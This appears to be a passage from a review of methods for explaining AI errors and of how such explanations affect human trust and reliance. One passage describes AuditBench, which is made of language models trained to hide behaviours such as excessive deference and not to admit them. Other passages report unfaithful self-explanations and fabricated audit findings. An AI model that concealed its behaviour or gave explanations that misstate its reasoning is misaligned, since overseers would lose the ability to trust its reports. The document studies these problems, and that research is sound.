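To explain new errors, a model would have to apply the skill to causes that weren't in its training, and Cheah and colleagues found little sign of this. After training on random words, Llama-3.1-8B reached a correlation of only 0.18 on opinions. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. The skill did carry over to new sets of questions when the kind of insertion stayed the same.

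### Training a model to describe its own computation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train models to answer three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates a particular internal feature?
- How would the output change if someone replaced the activations at a particular place?
- How would the answer change if someone removed part of the input?

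The researchers used existing methods, such as activation patching, to get the correct answers for training, then tested the model on new questions. For the third kind, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the trained model had to predict what the answer would have been without it. When a misleading hint has caused a wrong answer, correctly predicting the answer without the hint amounts to a short causal explanation of the error.

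The table shows how often each model gave a completely correct description of Qwen3-8B.

| Model giving the description | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that it would change in about half. Training made a large difference, and Qwen3-8B learned to describe itself better than Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe Qwen3-8B. A trained model could also save computing by predicting the result of a patch without running it. But the predictions were 64% accurate, so a developer would still have to run the patch to be sure.

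The advantage seems to come from similar activations rather than from anything unique to a model describing itself. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing its own features, while the older Llama-3-8B scored 77 on the same features and Qwen3-8B scored 70. Li and colleagues likewise found that models did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's.

Such training also changes the model, so its explanations may accurately describe the version that existed before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the same researchers, examined this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised changes to that behaviour. The behaviour still changed somewhat, so in some cases the old and new behaviour called for different explanations.

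In those cases, although the model had been trained only on explanations of its old behaviour, its explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements about stories from Reddit, and 63% on decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more and its explanations matched the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the answers and the explanations depended on the same activations. Across the many places they patched, patches that strongly affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because both tasks involve reading the same question, and in the model trained without the penalty it was 0.53. The higher figure is good evidence that a self-explanation can draw on the process behind the answer,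 at least in a model trained to explain itself.

The model also explained behaviour that its training explanations did not cover. It learned to answer nonsense questions during the same training but received no explanations for them. It still correctly explained the effect of hints on those answers 90.5% of the time.

It is less clear why this works. When Guo and colleagues corrupted some of the training explanations, the training worked only if at least 70% still fitted the model's current behaviour, and at 60% the effect disappeared. Yet training Qwen3-8B on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour also worked, even though these fitted Qwen's own behaviour on only 53% of examples. Qwen's accuracy in explaining itself fell from 88% to 69%, but its explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's. Perhaps random mistakes do more harm than another model's consistent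 differences. Guo and colleagues also report evidence against their account from an experiment with different learning rates.

In these experiments, researchers ask the model what would happen if the hint were removed, so it doesn't have to work out for itself that the hint might matter. The equivalent question for the husky would be whether the answer would change without the snow, which helps only someone who already suspects the snow. The training by Cheah and colleagues is more demanding in this respect, because the model has to bring up the factor itself. All of these experiments used text. Developers could build a similar test from pairs of pictures with and without snow, but a model would have to detect the snow before it could report it.

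### Driving models that state reasons

A driving model can produce a written reason with each manoeuvre, such as "slowing because a cyclist is merging". It is easy to check from a log whether the car did slow down. Checking whether the cyclist caused this takes an experiment, such as replaying the scene in a simulator without the cyclist. Here are three possible results:

| What the car did | Without the cyclist | What follows |
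|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Keeps its speed | The cyclist was a cause |
| Slowed | Still slows | Something else was enough to slow the car |
| Kept its speed | Not needed | The reason doesn't match the manoeuvre |

The second result is the easiest to miss. Suppose the car slowed because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle, but the explanation given was a nearby cyclist. That explanation would fit both the manoeuvre and the scene, so a passenger would have no reason to doubt it. This is more likely if developers train the model on reasons that people wrote while watching recorded drives, because the model then learns what people would say about such a scene.

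The model's reason can influence the manoeuvre only if the model writes it before choosing the manoeuvre. Even then, the manoeuvre may not depend on the reason. A developer can test this by changing "red light" to "green light" in the reason and checking whether the car still stops.

The reason a model gives for a manoeuvre can fit that manoeuvre and still mislead. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a written moral dilemma about driving, in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It continued straight and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, even though following that principle would have meant continuing straight again. The model answered each version only once, so chance might also explain the switch.

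A faithful reason can expose an error even when the system has no sign that anything is wrong. In the Tempe crash, 2.5 seconds before impact, such a reason might have been "continuing because the bicycle will stay in the left lane". It would have matched the car's behaviour and the system's own prediction, and anyone watching the road could have seen that it was wrong. They would have had very little time to act, and the explanation wouldn't have shown why the system had labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle.

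## Testing whether an error explanation is true

When a vision system misreads a picture in ordinary use, nobody knows the true cause, so an explanation can't be checked against it. Asking people whether the explanation seems right measures only its plausibility. In the husky case, most people would probably have blamed the dog's face and coat rather than the snow. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a persuasive explanation that doesn't match the model's decision process can hide failures and give users unjustified confidence.

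### Three tests

In a repair test, someone removes the named cause and checks whether the error disappears while unrelated outputs stay the same. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran this test on a mistake by the language model Gemma-3-27B. The model claimed that randomNum(10, 2), a function in a script, returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30. They sampled 30 answers to each version because a single changed answer could be chance.

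A repair can work even if the explanation is wrong. Telling a model the answer would correct almost any error, and GPT-5 came close to doing this when it supplied facts to weaker models in the routing experiment. A change can also push every answer in one direction, so the test has to include cases that the system originally got right. A failed repair is also hard to interpret, because a second sufficient cause may have produced the error anyway, or the change may have had no chance of working, as in the patching experiment that corrected almost nothing.

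In a planted-fault test, researchers build a known fault into a model, confirm that the model has it, and check whether an explanation method finds it. They should also run the method on a model without the fault to count false alarms. But planted faults may differ from natural ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that researchers treat the planted fault as the truth in these tests, although they have not thoroughly studied how to plant one. The fault has to be easy enough for the model to learn but still resemble a natural one.

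In a prediction test, someone uses the explanation to forecast which new inputs the system will get wrong, then runs the system on them. To pass, the forecasts must be more accurate than those made without the explanation. An explanation can pass even if it names a factor that merely accompanies the cause, as one citing rain might have for the cyclists in capes. Models' explanations of their own answers passed a version of this test, though another model's explanations did nearly as well. A true explanation of a one-off error, such as the one caused by a smudge, may not help predict any other errors.

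### What heat maps reveal about planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) trained a classifier on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The classifier then sorted empty skies and forests into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. They compared heat maps from 15 explanation methods with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two below 0.08. Most of the maps therefore revealed the fault, at least to someone who already suspected the background.

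The maps were less useful for other faults. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, the maps for those pictures looked much like maps from a model trained with the right labels. For several methods, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the maps hardly changed when the researchers randomized the weights in a network's upper layers. Such a map can't explain an error that arises in those layers.

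In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when users don't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training pictures. To check whether a model relied on the mark, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it moved more than 85% of these pictures to the marked class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

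The table shows how closely the heat maps for pictures with a tag matched a map that put all the weight on the tag. The ranges cover four methods.

| Pictures | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. A developer would blame the tag in both cases and be wrong in one. If the developer had only pictures without tags, the maps would have no tag to highlight, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they would then give no clear warning. For three of the four methods, the maps from faulty and normal models differed noticeably on such pictures, but a developer usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with.

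The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. People with no warning about possible faults gave the faulty models a median of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations, so they became less sure but did not reject the models. Among people who were warned, only those using a method called TCAV rejected the faulty models, giving them a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept affects a label, but someone has to name the concept first, so it can only confirm a suspicion about the tag that someone already has.

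### Newer tests with planted faults

Some recent tests vary the strength of the fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put a coloured patch on 0% to 100% of the dogs in a training set, in 17 steps. As the share rose, more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) applies a similar idea to named concepts, whose scores should fall as a model comes to rely on a planted shortcut instead. That test has only four levels, so even a high correlation could be due to chance.

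An auditor that can run its own experiments has less need to know in advance what to look for. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used models that predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical facts, such as age and blood pressure. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, and left 8 models clean. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by choosing inputs and reading the predictions. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws, but it found them in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. A script found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds to search for.

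The auditor also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. The task was easier than explaining a vision error because the inputs already had names. The researchers added each flaw to the model's output with a formula, so the audits don't show how well the method finds faults that a model has learned from data.

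How often a method detects planted faults depends partly on how researchers planted them. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, and not to admit them. An automated investigator did better on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than on those that had learned it from demonstrations.

Karvonen and colleagues provide the best reason to doubt that success with planted faults carries over to natural ones. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary prompts and measured how edits to those prompts changed the behaviours. A language model then had to predict whether a given edit would make a large difference. It could use one of three tools that describe a model's activations, all of which had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier work. None of the tools improved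 the predictions, whether the predictor was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did. The researchers excluded methods that change activations, such as patching, because these could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The result is therefore evidence against explaining natural errors by reading activations, but not against explaining them by changing activations.

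### Benchmarks for finding the failed step

Planted errors also serve as the answer key for benchmarks that test whether a judge, usually a language model, can find the step where a system failed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined one with 311 failed runs of an agent playing a household text game. The benchmark's developers caused an error at one of the 30 steps in each run. In one run, the agent decides to put a book on the sofa before it has found the book. To recognise the mistake, a judge should have to compare that step with an earlier one showing that the book isn't in the drawer.

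A simple classifier scored each step from its words alone, without the task or the other steps, and chose the step with the highest score. On runs held out from its training, it chose the right step in all 311 cases. When Xu and Gao deleted recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" and retrained it, it was still right in 306. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, was right in 58.8% of cases.

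Even if all the labels are correct, a high score on this benchmark can't show that a judge worked out how the failure happened. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the faulty steps state their mistakes plainly or carry traces of the way the developers inserted them. Judges could also use a cue unrelated to the mistake, because the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. Judges trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points.

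Another benchmark contains both planted and natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a similar word classifier each found 82 of its 163 faulty steps, but the classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Some of this difference may come from the subject, because all the coding failures were planted. Even so, a developer who chose between them by total score could pick a judge that misses most natural failures.

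A benchmark for finding which part of a self-driving car failed would need the same checks. If a classifier could identify the faulty part from the detector's output alone, a high score wouldn't show that a judge had compared the detector with the tracker and planner. Developers could also apply the repair test to the labels by correcting the blamed step and rerunning the system. Xu and Gao mention a method, DoVer, that does this.

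### Judges that don't see the picture

Having a language model assign causes to errors takes less work than running experiments on them. In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models 161 questions about scientific images, such as gels and pictures of cells. The best models got 26.5% right. To sort the failures, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question, the reference answer, and the model's wrong answer and written reasoning. Like the judge in Erol's study of a compressed model, Claude did not see the image. Claude put 83–93% of each model's failures into four categories that the researchers associate with reading the image, such as miscounting.

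A judge of this kind can identify where the written reasoning departs from the reference answer. If a model reports two values and adds them wrongly, the mistake is visible in the text. But when GPT-5.6 Sol counted five cells instead of six, it might have missed one cell or mistaken two cells for one. The judge can tell which happened only if the written reasoning shows it, and that reasoning may not match what caused the answer.

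The judge's instructions make the results harder to interpret. They define miscounting as not knowing the scientific rule for what to count, and tell the judge to avoid labels such as "raw perception". Lau and colleagues nevertheless treat miscounting as a failure to read the image, so these labels can't show whether the models lacked knowledge or misread the image. Human experts agreed with an automated judge in 99.9% of 4,685 cases, but that judge only decided whether answers were correct, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately the causes of errors were labeled.

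An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. When Claude Opus 5 could use code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, its accuracy rose from 24.4% to as much as 65.8%. This suggests that it already knew enough to answer many of the questions it had got wrong. But it also used over 100 times as many tokens, input and output combined, so some of the gain may have come from working longer rather than from seeing the image better.

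### A repair that works and a forecast that fails

An explanation can pass the repair test and still be a poor guide to new errors. Suppose a driving system labelled pedestrians as cyclists in 40 pictures from one evening drive, and the proposed explanation is that the railing behind them caused the error. When an engineer paints out the railing, the system labels 36 of the 40 pedestrians correctly. Painting out an equally large piece of wall corrects only 2. Removing the railing also leaves the labels of 118 of the 120 other objects in the pictures unchanged, so the explanation passes the test.

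The engineer then forecasts that the system will mislabel pedestrians in front of railings and tests this on 200 new pictures from many drives:

| New pictures | Pedestrians | Labelled as cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Railing, low sun | 10 | 9 |
| Railing, no low sun | 90 | 2 |
| No railing, low sun | 10 | 0 |
| No railing, no low sun | 90 | 2 |

The explanation predicts errors on 100 of the 200 pictures. Only 11 of those errors occur, and it misses 2 others, so it is right about 109 pictures. Predicting no errors at all would have been right about 187, so the explanation makes the forecast much worse. It would have passed a more lenient test that checked only whether errors are more common with a railing (11%) than without one (2%).

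The railing caused most of the original errors, but apparently only when the sun was low. All the original pictures came from one evening, so the repair test couldn't show that the light mattered. The explanation "a railing in low sun" would have predicted the result correctly for 195 of the new pictures. But the engineer thought of it after seeing those results, so it must be tested on another set of pictures.

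## What explaining errors does to trust and reliance

Most people who get an explanation of an error can't test it on 200 new pictures the way the engineer did with the railing, but they still have to decide whether to accept the system's next answer. An explanation can help with that decision, but in some experiments it made people accept more wrong answers or think less of a system that was usually right.

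### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will serve them well. Reliance is the person's behaviour, whether they follow the system's output or override it. Lee and See (2004) distinguish the two in *Trust in automation* because trust is only one influence on reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but rely on it because they have too much else to do.

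People can rely on automation too much, which researchers call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when the system's ability changes. If fog makes a car's vision system much worse, a driver who trusts it as much in fog as in sunshine has trust with poor resolution. They also say trust should be specific to a function or situation, as when a driver trusts the car to keep its lane but not to detect cyclists.

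These two properties matter most for error explanations. Someone who puts 70% trust in every answer from a system that is right 70% of the time is well calibrated on average, but can't tell which answers to reject. A good explanation of an error should make the person doubt the system in similar cases without changing their trust much in other cases.

### The camouflaged soldier

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known experiments on explaining errors. In three studies, students at Cameron University judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid helped them decide.

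The students first assumed that the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. But if the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the trust.

Restoring trust after a failure is called trust repair, and here an explanation achieved it. This was a good result when the aid was reliable, because the students had overreacted to a few errors, but the explanation also removed their justified distrust of an unreliable aid. Raising trust in both kinds of aid makes people more willing to use automation but no better at telling good automation from bad.

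The explanation in these studies covered why the aid might err in general, not what caused a particular mistake. People who learn that an aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a soldier could check for shadows whenever it reports a soldier. They could also feel reassured that its mistakes have an innocent cause, and accept its answers more often whether or not there are shadows.

### How more trust can mean more mistakes

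The second response can be costly. Suppose a person searching the slides alone is right 80% of the time and the aid is right 70% of the time. If the aid decides a share *r* of the cases, regardless of who is right, then

accuracy = 0.8 × (1 − r) + 0.7 × r = 0.8 − 0.1r

If an explanation raises r from 0.3 to 0.6, the person trusts and relies on the aid more, but their accuracy falls from 77% to 74%.

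The person would benefit from the aid only by following it selectively. Suppose that their errors are independent of the aid's. On 14% of slides (0.2 × 0.7) the person is wrong and the aid is right, and on 24% (0.8 × 0.3) it is the other way round. Let p be the share of the first group in which the person accepts the aid's answer, and q the share of the second. Then

accuracy = 0.80 + 0.14p − 0.24q

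| Accepts the aid's answer when only the aid is right (p) | Accepts it when only the person is right (q) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 74% |
| 60% | 20% | 83.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 94% |

With these figures, the person does better with the aid than alone only if p is more than about 1.7 times q. A rise in trust, or even in reliance, doesn't show whether people have moved from the first row to the second or to the third. Relatedly, Mueller and colleagues recommend measuring how well the person and the machine perform together, as well as how well each performs separately.

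### When explanations fail to raise trust

Some later experiments found no increase in trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to act as administrators of a company's social media account and pick out offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then relabelled them while seeing a classifier's labels. The analysis covers 286 people in nine groups.

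The researchers used three classifiers. One was right on 97% of test tweets, one on 76% and one on only 3%, because they had trained it with the labels reversed. Each classifier came with faithful explanations, random explanations or no highlights. A faithful explanation highlighted the four words that mattered most to the classifier. Given only those four words, the classifiers produced the same label as they did for the full tweet at least 97% of the time. A random explanation highlighted four words chosen by chance.

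Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire. The researchers also counted how often participants switched to the classifier's label when they had the chance. The last two columns separate switches that corrected a mistake from switches that introduced one.

| Classifier's accuracy | Explanation | Trust score | Switched when the classifier was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
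| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanation did. Groups using a more accurate classifier always reported at least as much trust as groups using a less accurate one. Explanations never raised the trust score. For the best classifier, even faithful explanations lowered it, perhaps because the highlighted words were not the ones a person would have chosen.

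With the best classifier, people who saw faithful explanations reported less trust than those who saw none, yet they accepted 36% of its wrong labels, while those who saw none accepted 6%. They also accepted wrong labels about as readily as right ones, while people without explanations were much more selective. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that faithfulness protects users. But the percentages rest on few decisions, because each group had about 30 people and the best classifier gave each person only about one wrong label. Papenmeier and colleagues also warn that this measure varied a lot and needs confirming.

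They conclude that a faithful explanation can't mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier was an extreme case, because its labels were almost always the opposite of what anyone could see. When there are only two possible answers, such a classifier is as informative as one that is right 97% of the time, since a user can reverse its labels. Participants still rated it as less predictable, apparently because they judged it by how often it was right rather than by whether its errors followed a pattern.

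Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, studied explanations of visual errors more directly. Their classifier read handwritten digits, and they explained each answer by showing the three training images most relevant to it. When the classifier took a 6 for a 0, for example, people saw training images labelled 0 that looked like 6s. A comparison group saw three unrelated digits. The researchers also varied the share of displayed answers that were wrong, from 3% to 60% in a first experiment with 165 people and from 4% to 28% in a second with 184.

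The explanations made wrong answers seem more correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of wrong answers rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. Ratings of right answers did not change reliably. People still recognised the errors, since even the higher averages are well below the middle of the scale. But the examples apparently helped justify the errors by making the classifier seem consistent with its training.

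None of this affected people's trust in the classifier as a whole, but the error rate did. People who saw 3% errors reported more trust than those who saw 30%, and trust at 60% was about the same as at 30%. Seeing more errors also made people judge each one less harshly. In the first experiment, people who saw 3% errors rated the correctness of wrong answers 1.23 on average, while those who saw 60% rated it 1.99.

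These results seem to conflict with the soldier studies, where an explanation did restore trust. One difference is that anyone can read a handwritten digit, so Ford and colleagues' participants could see how often the classifier was wrong. A student searching a slide for a camouflaged soldier is often unsure, and so has more reason to be influenced by what they are told about the aid. If this is why the results differ, explanations affect trust more when users have trouble checking the answers themselves.

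### Faulty explanations in a self-driving car

An explanation can also be wrong, and people may then think less of the system it describes. Kaufman's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), includes an experiment on this, which he and three colleagues also published as *What Did My Car Say?* (2024). Participants took simulated rides in a self-driving car that explained what it was doing and why. The explanations were accurate, slightly wrong or badly wrong. After each scene, participants rated how comfortable they were relying on the car, how satisfied with the explanation and how confident in the car's driving. The analysis draws on more than 5,000 ratings.

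Driving difficulty affected passengers' comfort more when explanations were slightly wrong than when they were accurate. When explanations were badly wrong, difficulty and possible harm mattered no more than they did with accurate ones, and the researchers infer that the size of the error outweighed the situation. Confidence in the driving followed a similar pattern, but satisfaction with the explanation did not. Passengers seemed more forgiving of a very bad explanation when the driving was difficult.

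When a car gives a wrong explanation, it is hard to say whether a passenger should trust its driving less. If the car says it is slowing for a cyclist and there is no cyclist, its vision system may have misread the road, which would be a good reason to worry. But the explanation may not match what the car detected, so the driving could still be sound, and a passenger who takes over might make the ride more dangerous.

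A designer therefore has to tell passengers what a faulty explanation implies, or build the car so that a faulty explanation implies something definite. If the car computes its manoeuvre from the same statement it shows the passenger, a false statement means the car is acting on false information.

### Errors inside and outside the training categories

Some errors have an obvious explanation. A model trained to recognise only cats and dogs is bound to mislabel a squirrel, and people may forgive that error more easily than mistaking a cat for a dog. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, tested this with 130 people recruited online.

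Participants saw grids of 15 labelled pictures and had 18 seconds to correct the mistakes in each. They started with a bonus of $5 and lost 25 cents for every picture left with the wrong label. Each grid contained five errors, and the model marked all five with a yellow border to show low confidence. The errors were cats and dogs with the wrong label for half the participants, and other small animals labelled as cats or dogs for the rest. Everyone knew that the model could classify only cats and dogs.

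| Measure | Errors on other animals | Errors on cats and dogs | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the model works (1–5) | 3.18 | 2.85 | Yes |
| How well the model performs (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.14 | No |
| Whether the model serves its purpose (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.81 | No |
| Willingness to rely on the model (1–7) | 3.60 | 3.51 | No |
| Errors corrected, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.57 | Yes |
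| Seconds taken per correction | 9.1 | 9.6 | Yes |

People who saw errors on other animals felt they understood the model better. Several commented that the model struggled with animals it had not learned, while people in the other group guessed at lighting, camera angle or breed. But understanding the errors did not make people noticeably more willing to rely on the model, and those who understood the errors better corrected fewer of them. Harris and colleagues suggest that these people became complacent, but say the difference is small and could be due to chance. The two groups also saw different pictures, so some of the effect may come from the animals themselves.

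The yellow borders marked every error, which should have made the task easy. Some participants relied on them. Others noticed that the model was wrong only when its confidence was low, but still checked every picture because they did not trust it. A reliable warning saves effort only if people believe that the unmarked answers are correct, and five grids may be too few to convince them.

The participants had no experience with the model before its errors began, so the experiment compares reactions to two kinds of failure and doesn't measure trust repair. To test repair, researchers would have to measure trust in both reliable and unreliable models before the errors, after them and again after an explanation. The explanation would count as a good repair if trust recovered more in the reliable models.

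### Practising on the system's errors

Developers can train people to expect errors beforehand, instead of explaining errors as they happen. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. They judged each review on their own, then saw an AI system's advice, with ten words highlighted to explain it, and gave a final answer. They did this for ten reviews before the training and ten after, and the advice was right for eight reviews in each set.

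In training, people worked through eight more reviews. For each one, they judged whether the advice was right and corrected any highlights they thought were misleading. They then learned whether the advice had been right and which highlights they should have changed. A comparison group of 57 people judged the same eight reviews without correcting highlights or getting feedback.

He and colleagues expected the training to help people recognise bad advice. For the 177 people who received it, the averages moved the wrong way:

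| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Accepted the advice when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Accepted the advice when it was wrong and they had been right | 36% | 39% |

Even before the training, people accepted good and bad advice at about the same rate. The last row is uncertain because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice per set. The system was right eight times in ten, so someone who accepted all its advice would have got 80% right. People thought it was right about six times in ten, and the training did not correct this.

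He and colleagues suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. The advice was wrong on four of the eight training reviews, well above the system's usual error rate, so the training did make the system look less accurate than it was. But people's estimates of its accuracy barely changed. The changes in the trained groups also did not differ significantly from those in the comparison group. The study took about 51 minutes, so tiredness could explain some of the decline.

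A more basic problem with the design may be that the researchers adjusted the "correct" highlights by hand, following guidelines for how a person should spot a fake review. Trainees therefore learned where the system's highlights differed from good human reasoning, but not what caused the system's errors. A highlighted word could be a poor reason for calling a review fake without having caused the error.

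### Teaching people where a model fails

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, had more success by describing the kinds of question that a language model tends to get wrong. They built on a 2023 experiment in which Hussein Mozannar and colleagues found such patterns automatically and taught them to users. That teaching made people more accurate when they classified pictures with help from an image-recognition model, but made no difference when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo.

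Stringham and colleagues suspected that the final score was a poor measure of what people had learned, because someone can rightly decide not to ask the model and still get the question wrong. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model on each of 20 exam questions, with "unsure" as a third option. Participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

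After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. People without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, while those with one gained 11. The results varied greatly by subject:

| Subject of the question | Right predictions before | Right predictions after |
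|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Marketing | 50% | 67% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned nearly all the subjects in which people improved. In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A description is useful only if people can recognise the cases it covers. Someone who learns that a vision system fails on "cluttered scenes" could apply that description to the wrong images, because people will disagree about which scenes are cluttered.

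The experiment was small and had no group that repeated the questions without any teaching, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends after finding that many online workers misunderstood the task. The experiment also did not test the final decision, and knowing when to avoid the model is useful only to someone who can find the answer another way.

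Teaching people a model's error patterns is also limited by how many of its errors those patterns cover. Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three of the matching questions wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger model GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A person who learned that topic perfectly would have no warning of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors. And on a topic where the model is wrong one time in three, avoiding the model helps only people who would be right more than two-thirds of the time alone. As models improve, there may be fewer simple patterns left to teach.

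### Is accuracy a better basis for trust?

The results on tweets and digits suggest that developers who want people to trust a system should make it accurate and show people that it is, rather than spend much effort on explanations. Accuracy is also easier to verify, because anyone with a set of labelled pictures can measure it, while checking an explanation requires testing it with repairs, planted faults or forecasts. Even a faithful explanation can do harm, which may be what happened when people accepted the tweet classifier's wrong labels.

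A user who knows only an aid's average accuracy can't tell which of its answers to doubt. Suppose an aid helps people look for soldiers in slides, half of which show open ground and half deep shade. The aid is right on 95% of the open slides and 45% of the shaded ones, or 70% overall, while a person is right on 80% of both. A user who knows only the averages should ignore the aid and will score 80%. One who also knows that shadows cause the aid's errors can follow it on open ground, ignore it in shade, and score 87.5%.

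But the explanation has to be true. If it wrongly gave open ground as the cause of the errors, the user would follow the aid in shade, ignore it elsewhere, and score 62.5%, which is worse than having no explanation and no aid.

Supporters of accuracy can answer that users don't need to know the cause, because the developer could publish two figures, 95% for open ground and 45% for shade. This is a strong answer if someone has measured the right conditions. It is weaker when the system meets something new, and He and colleagues point out that accuracy on a test set may not reflect how much to trust a system on unfamiliar data. Someone who knows that dark patches confuse the aid can guess that burnt ground will too, although no test included it.

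*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) argues that users need both an explanation and a measure of the system's uncertainty for each case. The paper presents no experiment but illustrates the argument with a military analyst whose vision system identifies enemy vehicles. For one picture, the explanation shows that the system relied on a vehicle's camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, so she has reason to doubt the label. The system's average accuracy or a high confidence score would not have given her that reason.

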